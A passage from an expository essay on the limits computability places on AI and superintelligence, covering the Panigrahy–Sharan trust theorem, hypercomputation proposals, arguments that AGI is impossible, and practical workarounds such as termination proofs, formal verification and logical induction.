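
The computer scientists Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan draw a stronger conclusion from similar mathematics. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no AI can have all three of the properties in their title. Their 2026 version for FORC, a conference on responsible computing, has the more cautious title *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* and defines the properties as follows:

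- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on proof, on experience or on both.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

For the proof, let A be a system that judges whether programs always halt. In the simplest case, A always gives an answer and makes no random choices. The proof uses this program:

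```
G():
    if A(G) answers "always halts":
        loop for ever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A answers that G always halts, G loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G always halts. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G always halts, but A can only answer "don't know". By the definition above, A does not have human-level reasoning.

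A more elaborate program extends the result to systems that make random choices or sometimes never answer. Instead of running A, it takes a record of a run of A as part of its input and checks whether each step is genuine. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps t, people who trust A can show in a few lines that a particular program will not stop within t steps, but A must run for almost t steps to reach that answer. This version applies even to problems that a computer could solve by brute force.

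Panigrahy and Sharan point out that retraining A on G or giving it another axiom would not help for long, because the new system would have its own G.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion about human-level reasoning depends on an unequal comparison. As in Putnam's objection to Lucas, people prove only that G halts if A is accurate, and A can prove this too. To conclude that G halts, people assume that A is accurate. A cannot safely assume this about itself, because it would then answer "always halts" and G would loop. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that people's conclusion depends on this assumption, and they say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. Unlike Lucas, they do not claim that people can see that the machine is accurate.

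If the trust rests on experience, people's proof that G halts depends on a premise they believe on the evidence, so it is not a proof in the ordinary sense. A might have the same evidence about its own record and report that G very probably halts. Panigrahy and Sharan show that probabilities do not remove every such case. If a system always gives an answer and its stated probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.25, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains. But in this theorem, too, the system is asked about a program that depends on the system's own answer.

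The roles of human and AI can also be reversed. If a careful mathematician's judgments are computable, someone could write a version of G that consults a simulation of her, and an AI that trusted her could prove something that she could not correctly assert. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, she would not have human-level reasoning either.

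## Whether a superintelligence could build a machine stronger than a Turing machine

New axioms let a computable mind prove more, but it will still fail on some halting questions. To answer all of them, a superintelligence would need a physical process that no program can reproduce. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, there is no such process. Nobody has proved the thesis, so physicists and computer scientists have looked for designs that would violate it.

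### Oracles and the questions above them

Turing described an oracle machine in the 1939 paper that introduced ordinal logics. It is a Turing machine with one extra kind of step, in which it writes a question on its tape and the correct answer appears. Turing did not explain how the oracle would find the answers, and said only that it could not be a machine. A halting oracle answers questions of the form "does program p halt on input x?", where p is a program that does not consult an oracle.

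A mathematician with a halting oracle could settle many questions quickly. One example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check these numbers in order and stop at the first exception, so asking the oracle whether the program ever stops settles the conjecture. Another program can search for a proof of any given statement from the axioms of ZFC, and a third can search for a proof of its negation. Asking the oracle whether each of these two programs stops is enough to learn whether ZFC proves the statement, refutes it or does neither.

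The same approach does not work for the twin prime conjecture, which is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. For any number n, the oracle can determine whether a search for such a pair above n ever succeeds. A program that consults the oracle could try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first n with no pair above it. The conjecture is true if this program runs for ever. But the oracle cannot determine whether it does, because the oracle only works for programs that do not use it.

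No program that uses a halting oracle can answer every halting question about programs that use the same oracle. The halting proof still works because, if a proposed halting decider can consult the oracle, so can the program built to contradict it. A stronger oracle could answer these questions, but the programs that use the stronger oracle have their own halting problem, and so on without end.

Davis explains in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006) that a theorem by the logician Emil Post relates how non-computable a problem is to its logical complexity. An oracle at level n can decide every statement of arithmetic with at most n alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is". Goldbach's conjecture is at the first level because it needs only a "for every". The twin prime conjecture is at the second because for every number there must be a larger pair of twin primes.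 A superintelligence with a halting oracle would not be bound by the limit on ordinary programs, but the same limit would apply to it one level higher.

### Infinitely many steps in two seconds

One proposal is a machine that speeds up without limit. If its first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the first n steps take 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds, so the machine finishes every step before two seconds have passed. Bertrand Russell made a similar observation in 1936, and remarked that running through all the digits of π was "medically impossible" but not logically impossible.

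To solve the halting problem, the machine simulates p and switches on a lamp if p halts. After two seconds, the lamp is on if p halts and off if it doesn't. In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, the philosopher Vincent Müller objects that such a machine has no last step, so its rules do not determine its state at two seconds. The lamp partly avoids this problem because the machine switches it at most once, but we still have to assume that the lamp stays off if the machine never switches it on.

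The physical obstacles are worse. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) points out that the machine needs exponentially growing energy, and that its parts must eventually move faster than relativity allows or become so small that quantum effects matter. By the 61st step, light has time to cross only about the width of an atom. The 145th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail. A laptop completes the 144 steps before that in well under a microsecond. A machine whose first step takes a nanosecond would reach the Planck time about 30 steps sooner. The idea works only in Newtonian physics, which sets no maximum speed or minimum size.

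### A computer that runs for ever outside a black hole

Under general relativity, a machine might be able to complete infinitely many steps at ordinary speed. Two clocks that part and meet again can show different times, depending on the paths they took. A Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after the philosophers of physics David Malament and Mark Hogarth, is an extreme case. It contains a path along which a clock ticks forever. Signals sent from anywhere on that path can reach a particular event, and a traveller on another path arrives at the same event after a finite time by her own clock.

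She can use this to answer a halting question. She sends a computer along the endless path with instructions to run p and signal if p halts, and then travels to the event. If she has received a signal by the time she arrives, p halts; otherwise it runs for ever. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012), by the mathematician Gábor Etesi, gives the example of a computer that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. A traveller who received no signal could conclude that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent.

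Such spacetimes are easy to construct mathematically. Timpson's *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes a toy example by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton, who take ordinary flat spacetime, remove one point, and rescale times and distances so that a path towards the missing point becomes infinitely long. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) explains that Hogarth defined a series of more elaborate spacetimes whose computers decide the successive levels above the halting problem, and one whose computers decide all of arithmetic. But mathematics alone cannot show that any of these spacetimes exist in nature, and Timpson considers the question of physical realisability all-important.

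In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002), Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed a more physical candidate, a slowly rotating black hole. The computer stays outside while the programmer falls in. Einstein's equations give an ideal hole of this kind a second horizon inside the first. The programmer reaches it after a finite time by her own watch, and before she does, signals from the entire infinite future of the outside world can catch up with her.

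The programmer could never come back out of the black hole to report the answer. The computer's signals would reach her with ever higher frequency and energy, and physicists have debated whether this radiation would burn up everything near the inner horizon. The radiation may also change the interior so much that the ideal solution no longer describes it. The computer needs unlimited memory and energy and must never break down. If it has any fixed chance of failing each year, it will almost certainly fail eventually, and the programmer cannot tell a broken computer from a program that never halts.

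The black hole would also have to last forever, but physicists expect black holes to evaporate. One with the mass of the Sun would take roughly 10⁶⁷ years. In that time, a computer that executes a billion steps a second would complete about 3 × 10⁸³ steps. The programmer might learn, in a short time by her own watch, whether p halts within that many steps. This would be much faster than running p on an ordinary computer, but an ordinary computer could eventually get the same answer.

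The method may also fail for a more general reason. Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture is, roughly, that in every physically reasonable spacetime the state of the universe at one moment determines what happens everywhere else. Wüthrich's *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) shows that no Malament–Hogarth spacetime has this property, so if Penrose is right, the method requires a spacetime that is not physically reasonable.

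### Infinitely precise constants

Analogue devices would get their power from a physical quantity instead of extra time. In a 1999 article in *Scientific American*, Copeland and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot imagined an oracle that stores an exact amount of electric charge. The binary digits of that amount encode the halting sequence, like those of the probability of heads in Phillips's coin example. A device that could measure the charge to any number of digits could look up the answer to any halting question.

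But electric charge comes in whole electrons. One coulomb, a large charge for an ordinary capacitor, is about 6 × 10¹⁸ electrons, a number with only about 62 or 63 binary digits. The device could therefore store the answers to about 60 halting questions. Other quantities might vary continuously, but each further digit requires a more precise measurement, and noise allows only finitely many digits to be read, while the list of programs is infinite.

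The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann's neural networks raise the same issue. If the connection strengths in her networks are fractions, the networks compute exactly what Turing machines do. If the strengths can be arbitrary real numbers with infinitely many digits, then for any infinite list of yes-or-no questions, some network can answer them all. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in *Precision and Turing-computability* (Costa, 2002), Davis objected that "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs."

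Costa replies that the network's inputs are finite and computable. He says the interesting result concerns what the networks can do quickly, and that he is not claiming anyone could build one. In a reasonable time, they can solve the same problems as an ordinary computer that receives a short piece of advice for each input length. This is a theorem, but the advice can be non-computable. Moving the non-computable information from the input to the connection strengths does not explain where anyone would get it. Davis (2002) answers that he was objecting to the claim, in the subtitle of Siegelmann's book, that her networks go "Beyond the Turing Limit".

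Davis's objection does not apply to the accelerating machine or the computer outside the black hole. Both start with an ordinary program and finite data. Their extra power comes from completing infinitely many steps, and that requirement is the problem with them. Grabowska and Gunia appeal to the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region of finite size and energy can contain. For a kilogram of matter within a sphere of one metre radius, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. The bound rules out storing an infinite list of answers in a single object, but it still allows a machine that keeps growing, as a Turing machine's tape does, and exploits a law whose effects no program can calculate. Physicists know of no law that anyone could use in this way.

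Standard quantum computers cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, since an ordinary computer can simulate them. The state of a single quantum bit corresponds to a point on a sphere, whose coordinates can have infinitely many digits. In principle, those digits could record which programs halt, which no Turing machine can compute. But a measurement does not reveal the digits, and an engineer would already need to know which programs halt to set them.

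The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a less standard quantum method that does not require building the answers into the machine. It is meant to determine whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution, a problem that is undecidable in general. Kieu would build a quantum system in which each possible solution has an energy equal to the square of its error, so the lowest energy is zero if and only if the equation has a solution. According to quantum theory, a system that starts in its lowest-energy state will very probably stay there if its conditions change slowly enough. How slow the change must be depends on how close the second-lowest energy comes to the lowest one along the way, and no program can calculate a safe waiting time for every equation. An experimenter who waits for any fixed time may therefore read off the wrong state.

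### Whether anyone could recognise an oracle

Suppose a superintelligence claims to have built a machine stronger than a Turing machine. Davis imagines engineers presenting such a machine and guaranteeing that its output is an infinite sequence no program can produce. However long the audience watches, it will see only finitely many terms, and some program produces those same terms. No finite set of observations can therefore distinguish a halting oracle from an ordinary computer with the right answers stored in it.

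Mike Stannett drew the opposite conclusion in a 2001 report, *Hypercomputation is experimentally irrefutable*. The same finite record is also the beginning of infinitely many non-computable sequences, so observation alone cannot prove that nature is computable either. Defenders of hypercomputation can also argue that no finite set of tests proves that a pocket calculator with enough memory would add every pair of numbers correctly. We trust the calculator because we understand how it works, and we might trust an oracle for the same reason.

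The comparison is partly fair. Anyone can check a particular sum with pencil and paper, but there is no general way to check an oracle's answer that a program "runs for ever", and the same is true of Yudkowsky's light in the sky. Some of these answers can be proved, so a superintelligence could test the box by first recording its answers about a million programs and then trying to prove which ones halt. If the box were right in every case the superintelligence could settle, luck could be ruled out. The box might still be a very good theorem prover, though, or fail only on programs that nobody can analyse.

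A well-tested theory of how the box works would be better evidence than a list of its successes, but experiments can test the theory only to finite precision and over finite times. A rival theory could fit every experiment so far and still predict that the box will make mistakes on programs nobody has tested. Scientists normally prefer the simpler theory in such cases, and they are usually right to. The box's answers would then be as trustworthy as an extrapolation in physics, but less certain than a proof.

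Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation* argues that people treat the Turing machine as the limit of all possible machines because they misread Church and Turing. *Introduction to Hypercomputation* (2000), which he wrote with Proudfoot, treats the possibility of a stronger machine as an open question about the physical world. Toby Ord's survey *Hypercomputation* (2002) makes a similar case and adds that such machines would weaken the impact of Gödel's theorem. If a physical process reliably settled statements that no accepted axioms prove, mathematicians could learn those truths without a proof. Copeland and Ord are right that logic does not exclude such a machine, but an open question is not evidence that one can exist.

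### The claim that physics is already non-algorithmic

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that incompleteness shows that nature goes beyond computation. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system whose axioms a program can list. The theory must be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem some true statements in its language cannot be proved within it. They say that these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that a complete theory needs an additional "truth predicate", which certifies true statements that no algorithm can derive. They also conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, because a simulation runs an algorithm.

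Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse what a system can prove with what it can do. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. A pattern of cells can act as a universal computer, so no algorithm can determine for every pattern whether it ever settles down. But any laptop can apply the rules to compute the next generation without answering that undecidable question, and the same would be true of running a universe with computable laws. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) quotes a description of such behaviour as "though determined, ... unpredictable even from total knowledge of the initial condition".

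This reply is convincing because, if the laws are computable, a simulation can work out the microscopic state of a black hole at any time from the initial conditions, even if doing so takes impossibly long. The unprovable statements concern questions such as whether something ever happens in an unlimited future.

The physical examples that Faizal and colleagues cite are similar. One is the spectral gap, which separates a material's lowest energy from its next possible energy. No algorithm can determine for every material whether it has one, but this theorem is about idealised materials of infinite size. A program could in principle calculate the energies of any finite sample. *Physical unknowables* explains that the halting problem applies to a physical system if somebody can embed a universal computer in it. This kind of undecidability therefore comes from the system's ability to compute,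 and isn't evidence that the system can do more than a Turing machine can.

Faizal and colleagues also misstate a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin proved that a formal system has a bound such that it cannot prove, of any particular string, that the string's shortest description is longer than the bound. They claim instead that every sentence whose shortest description exceeds the bound is undecidable. A counterexample is the sentence "n = n", where n is a random number with a billion digits. The sentence is at least as complex as n, but it has a trivial proof. A commenter in the online discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* (Denkenberger, 2025) passes on another objection, that the paper never explains why anyone could build a physical counterpart of the undecidable statements.

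Khan (2026) defends the paper in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*. He calls it "brave and highly original" and suggests treating non-algorithmic understanding as part of nature itself, not mainly as a human ability. That would make the proposal depend less on the Lucas–Penrose argument, which Faizal and colleagues use to support it. But it would not supply the missing evidence that nature contains the truth predicate. Faizal and colleagues define the predicate so that no algorithm can reproduce it, and their conclusion about simulations follows from that definition.

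The physicist David Wolpert's *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) starts from the opposite assumption, the physical Church–Turing thesis, and reaches a different result. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert later asked whether universes could simulate one another in a closed loop. Neither approach shows whether the thesis is true.

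Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, gives a more modest account of what Gödel's theorem means for physics. General relativity breaks down inside black holes, which Romero takes as a sign that physicists need a better theory. Gödel's theorem does not prevent them from writing that theory as a set of axioms. If the axioms fail to prove something physicists need, they can choose different ones.

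### What intelligence could contribute

A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding out whether usable non-computable physics exists. It could develop a theory of quantum gravity, work out what the theory implies for the interiors of black holes, and design experiments that human physicists would not think of. If the theory described a process that answers halting questions, the superintelligence might find a way to build a machine that uses it. Even if the superintelligence were itself computable, that would not prevent it from building such a machine, as Chalmers's example of the robot arm shows.

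A superintelligence's search for the right theory of physics would also have limits. In *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd defines the theory of everything as the most concise description of all the laws of physics, and shows that no algorithm can find the most concise description in general. Suppose that a program of length L could calculate the length of the shortest description of any number. A slightly longer program could use it to find the smallest number whose shortest description is longer than L plus a billion. But the second program would itself describe that number, and it is far shorter than L plus a billion, so the first program cannot exist. A computable superintelligence therefore has no general way to confirm that its theory is the shortest possible. It could still find a correct theory, since physicists do not need to prove that a theory is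 the shortest before they use it.

A superintelligence could not change the laws of physics. If those laws are computable, a Turing machine could simulate any device the superintelligence builds, even one that no human could understand. Non-computable laws would not help either if they added only random events, which are no more useful than coin tosses for answering halting questions. In either case, the superintelligence might be able to explain why a halting oracle is impossible, much as physicists use thermodynamics to explain why nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

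## How people and machines work around undecidable problems

Several writers conclude from the limits of computation that machines will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is usually defined as an AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people can. The usual reply is that people cannot solve the halting problem either, but are still intelligent because they find ways around it.

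### The argument that general AI is impossible

InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026), a Ukrainian news article, argues that an AGI would be a computing system, so the halting theorem would apply to it and it could not guarantee a solution to every problem. The article takes this to refute the idea of a technological singularity, which it presents as a promise that self-improving machines will eventually solve everything. The premises are correct, but Chalmers's argument for a singularity, for example, requires only machines far more intelligent than people.

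*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that if an AGI must solve every problem, no algorithmic system can be one, because some problems are undecidable. If the definition covers only a limited range of tasks, "general" means competent within that range, so its meaning depends entirely on which tasks are chosen. People do not meet the unlimited definition either, unless they can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

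In *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (2025), Max Schlereth uses the ordinary human-level definition, so his argument would matter more if it worked. He claims that for any program and any margin of error, there is a problem on which the program misses the best answer by at least that margin. Whether a program stays within the margin on every problem depends only on what it computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can tell which programs do so. Schlereth infers from this that no program does.

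That does not follow. Many programs add correctly, even though no algorithm can tell which programs do. Rice's theorem also covers only properties that some programs have. If no program stayed within the margin, an algorithm could decide the question for every program by always printing "no". Schlereth's proof therefore assumes that the kind of program he wants to rule out exists.

His conclusion is true for some classes of problem, including halting questions, but he would still have to show that people do better on them. He writes that humans decide non-computable problems "and may still be wrong", but a program can also give answers that may be wrong. An anonymous commenter makes this point in the discussion of *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, a post about a later part of the same theory. The commenter suggests that a machine could run for a fixed number of steps and give a random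 answer if it hasn't finished by then, and adds that people have never shown that they can make near-optimal decisions on infinitely many tasks, since nobody does infinitely many tasks.

Schlereth also argues that an AI with a finite set of symbols cannot invent new concepts. He says an AI that knew only Newtonian physics could never arrive at Einstein's idea that time is relative. But Newton and Einstein wrote with much the same alphabet, and a new concept needs only a new combination of old symbols. Fixed rules don't prevent this either, because a universal machine can run any program even though its own rules are fixed.

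*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe, argues that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, according to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, explains their reasoning that human-level AI would require a software emulation of the brain, but the brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough. Landgrebe and Smith give the halting theorem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean.

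Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that no known mathematics is good enough. Unlike the halting proof, their argument derives no contradiction from the assumption that somebody could find better models. They rely partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that nobody will. Rapaport also doubts that an AGI would have to copy the brain, because it only needs to perform within the range of human ability. For instance, Landgrebe and Smith want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable. Rapaport thinks the test should be whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

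Schlereth, like Landgrebe and Smith, asks more of a machine than people can deliver, so the reply about human intelligence is a good one. But it doesn't explain how people work around undecidable problems, or whether a machine can use the same methods.

### Two loops

Programmers can often prove that a loop they write will end. An example is Euclid's algorithm, which is about 2,300 years old and finds the largest whole number that divides both a and b:

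```
while b > 0:
    r = remainder when a is divided by b
    a = b
    b = r
```

For 252 and 105, the remainders are 42, 21 and 0, and the answer is 21. The loop stops for every pair of whole numbers because each remainder is smaller than the divisor, b, and becomes the next b. Since b is a whole number that shrinks at every step, it must reach zero. If b starts at 105, the loop runs at most 105 times. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, and nobody has to run the program to check it.

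Turing recommended this method in a 1949 talk, *Checking a Large Routine*. He suggested that programmers name a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops, so that someone else could check that it stops. He added that a mathematician would naturally use an ordinal, since every countdown from an ordinal ends.

The Collatz rule makes an equally short loop:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even:
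        n = n / 2
    otherwise:
        n = 3n + 1
```

Starting from 27, n climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Since n often grows, it cannot serve as the shrinking quantity, and nobody knows of another quantity that always shrinks. Still, n tends to shrink over many steps, which is a reason to expect the loop to end. Tripling an odd number and adding one gives an even number, which the loop halves at least once. Half of such numbers can be halved again, half of those a third time, and so on, for an average of two halvings. Each odd number is therefore typically about three quarters of the one before. But this describes typical numbers, and a single starting number that never reached 1 would refute the conjecture.

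Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can decide, for every rule similar to the Collatz rule and every starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture itself may still be provable, but no general method for such rules will settle it, so a proof has to use something particular to the Collatz rule.

### Refusing programs and answering "don't know"

A programming language can rule out loops like Collatz by requiring every loop's number of repetitions to be fixed before it starts. Every program in such a language halts. The Linux operating system applies a similar restriction to small programs that users load into its core, where an endless loop could freeze the whole computer. Until 2019, its checker rejected any of these programs that contained a loop. It now accepts loops if it can confirm that they end soon enough.

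A language in which every program halts cannot express some useful programs, including its own interpreter, which runs any program p in the language on any input. If it could express its interpreter, the language would also contain a program that takes the text of p, runs p on that text, and adds one to the result. Given its own text, this program would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns, which is impossible. The interpreter would always halt, because every program it runs halts, so the language excludes at least one harmless program along with those that loop forever.

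A checker can take any program as input if it is allowed to answer "don't know". It might look for a quantity that shrinks at every step, which would show that the program halts, and for evidence that the program must run forever. If it finds neither, it answers "don't know". Such a checker can avoid ever being wrong, but it will leave infinitely many programs undecided.

Testing cannot replace such arguments. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model trained on records of running programs, points out that nobody can confirm that a program halts on every input by trying the inputs one at a time. A guess can still be useful if it comes with evidence that a simple program can check. In the tests in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), a language model that predicts that a program will run for ever must also supply a "witness", a formal description of how the program does so. Another program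 validates the witness, so it doesn't matter how the model arrived at its guess.

Some programs that never halt have no witness of this kind. If they all had one, a program could decide the halting problem for any program p by running p while searching through all possible witnesses, since eventually either p would halt or a valid witness would turn up.

### Software that comes with a proof

Programmers can also write a program together with a proof that it behaves as it should. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) gives the example of a program that calculates a citizen's tax. The program should at least stop and produce an amount. A tax office can refuse any program that comes without a proof.

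Producing such proofs, which computer scientists call formal verification, has taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had done this kind of work on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). A proof checker can check them, so nobody has to read them all.

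The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each test enters a library at a particular point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for 239 such entry points rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

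The proofs do not show that the libraries give the right answers, or that they are safe when other software uses them in ways the tests do not. They apply to a real computer only as far as it behaves like the model. Undecidability was never strictly the obstacle, because the size limit leaves finitely many inputs, and on a machine with finite memory a program could in principle decide every case by brute force. Claude's proofs made the task practical. Proofs of this kind can also cover inputs of any size, as the argument about Euclid's algorithm does.

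In some cases Claude repaired a bug before proving the code safe. A solver for the halting problem cannot do this, because it has to judge each program as written. Programmers who cannot tell whether a loop ends usually rewrite it.

### Asking an easier question or accepting mistakes

Answering a slightly different question is often enough. Whether a program stops is undecidable in general, but anyone can check whether it stops within a million steps by running it and counting. Adding a step limit to any program guarantees that it stops. However, the limit sometimes cuts a program off just before it would have found the answer, and the timeout alone doesn't show whether more time would have helped.

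The change can also be mathematical. No algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. But Tarski found an algorithm that can always tell whether such an equation has a solution in real numbers. That is enough for an engineer choosing the length of a beam, but it may be no use to a number theorist, because an equation such as x² = 2 has a solution in real numbers and none in whole numbers.

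Other people try to answer the whole question and accept some wrong answers. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every computer virus without raising false alarms. People still install antivirus software because catching most viruses is worth an occasional mistake.

However, a low error rate can mean very little. Hamkins and the mathematician Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that, for one common design of Turing machine, a simple program can correctly decide for almost every machine whether it halts. The proportion it gets right approaches 100% as the machines get larger. In this design the tape has an end on one side, and nearly all randomly chosen machines soon run off it, so the program only has to check for that. The program would not help with the Collatz conjecture, because the programs people care about are nothing like random ones.

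### Guessing and revising

A reasoner can also answer immediately and correct the answer later. To judge whether a program halts, it can answer "never halts" and start running the program. If the program halts, the reasoner changes the answer to "halts". This procedure reaches the right answer for every program after at most one revision. Mathematicians call a problem limit-computable if some procedure can solve it this way, revising its guess finitely many times and ending on the right answer. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently published the idea in 1965.

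The halting problem is therefore limit-computable even though it is undecidable. The procedure's answer of "halts" is certain, but its answer of "never halts" could still change, even after a trillion years. No program can calculate how long to wait for each program before trusting "never halts", because we could then decide the halting problem by waiting that long.

This method also fails on some questions. For the twin prime conjecture, the obvious procedure guesses that there are no more pairs, and repeats that guess each time it finds another pair. If the conjecture is true, the procedure will be wrong infinitely often. A variant of the halting proof shows that no revising procedure can always settle on the right answer to whether a given revising procedure eventually settles on "yes". Suppose a procedure G could. We could then build a revising procedure D that keeps checking G's current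 guess about D and gives the opposite answer. If G settles on "D will settle on yes", D settles on "no", and if G settles on the reverse, D settles on "yes", so G is wrong about D in both cases.

The logician Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the limit-computable problems are exactly the ones a program with a halting oracle can solve. A program that guesses and revises can therefore eventually reach the right answer to the same questions, but it can't guarantee that its current answer is correct. Neither method can solve the halting problem for programs that themselves use a halting oracle.

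### Incompleteness for reasoners who correct themselves

Lucas's argument has a problem when people correct their mistakes. There may be no program that can list all the claims they never withdraw, and if there is none, the usual incompleteness theorems do not apply to those claims.

*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (Savelyev, 2022) extends both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to machines that can withdraw statements they have asserted. Such a machine prints statements of arithmetic, each with a plus sign to assert it or a minus sign to withdraw it. A statement is stable if the machine asserts it and never withdraws it. For example, a machine might assert of every equation that it has no whole-number solution, then search for solutions and withdraw the claim if it finds one. The stable claims are exactly the true ones, a set that no ordinary program could list.

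Savelyev proves that if the stable statements imply the axioms of Peano arithmetic and meet certain consistency conditions, there is a statement of arithmetic that they neither prove nor refute. Anyone who has the machine's program can construct this statement. The weakest condition, which resembles the extra assumption in Gödel's original proof, is that the stable statements never prove that some number has a checkable property while also proving that each individual number lacks it. Stable statements that meet this condition cannot prove that they do, which is the counterpart of Gödel's second theorem.

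Ordinary consistency would not be enough for these results, because a revising machine can arrive at axioms that are both consistent and complete, meaning that they settle every question of arithmetic. The machine goes through all the statements of arithmetic in order and tentatively adds each one to Peano arithmetic. Whenever it finds a contradiction, it goes back and replaces the offending statement with its negation. Its choice for each statement eventually stops changing. Some of the final axioms must be false, however, because the truths of arithmetic are not limit-computable.

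Savelyev applies his theorem to an idealised humanity that does mathematics for ever and records what most people accept. He assumes that if the physical processes behind this record are computable, the statements that people never withdraw are the stable output of some program. If those statements also meet the weakest condition, there is a truth of arithmetic that humanity will never prove. He thinks it inconceivable that they would fail it, because human knowledge seems to converge on the truth. That is a reasonable hope but not a theorem, and someone who agrees with Turing that people are fallible can doubt it. His theorem applies equally to a computable superintelligence that keeps revising its axioms, so being able to correct its mistakes would not free it from incompleteness.

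### Probabilities for undecided statements

Mathematicians often have opinions about statements they cannot prove. Ordinary probability theory does not easily describe these opinions, because it requires a reasoner to consider every logical consequence of a belief at least as probable as the belief itself. A reasoner certain of the axioms would therefore have to be certain of every theorem.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, published *Logical Induction*, a theory that drops this requirement. It treats degrees of belief as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day a theorem prover outputs more theorems, traders buy and sell, and the prices change. Prices that evolve this way form a logical inductor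 if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This condition has many consequences. If the prices of a statement and its negation kept adding up to 90 cents, a trader could keep buying both and gain 10 cents each time, so in the long run the prices have to add up to a dollar. Or suppose a simple rule generates an endless list of programs that all halt, but only after a very long time. If the market kept underpricing the claim that the next program halts, a trader could profit from the pattern. The inductor therefore learns to assign a high probability to each program on the list halting, long before anyone could run it to the end.

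Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that satisfies their condition, though it is far too slow to use. Its prices approach a dollar for every provable statement and zero for every refutable one. For an independent statement, the price settles strictly in between. So if a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove this, the price of the statement that it never halts settles below a dollar. But for programs that never halt, the algorithm's prices do approach zero for the claim that they will halt within any time limit that a program can calculate. The guessing procedure would be right about such a program from the start, but its answer would not indicate how far to trust it.

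A statement can also refer to the inductor's own prices, much as D uses H's answers. For example, each day's statement could be true exactly if its price that day is below 50 cents. A price below 50 cents is then too low, because the statement is true, and any other price is too high, because the statement is false. The prices of these statements approach 50 cents, which avoids exploitation but doesn't show which statements are true.

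### Whether changing the problem is itself computable

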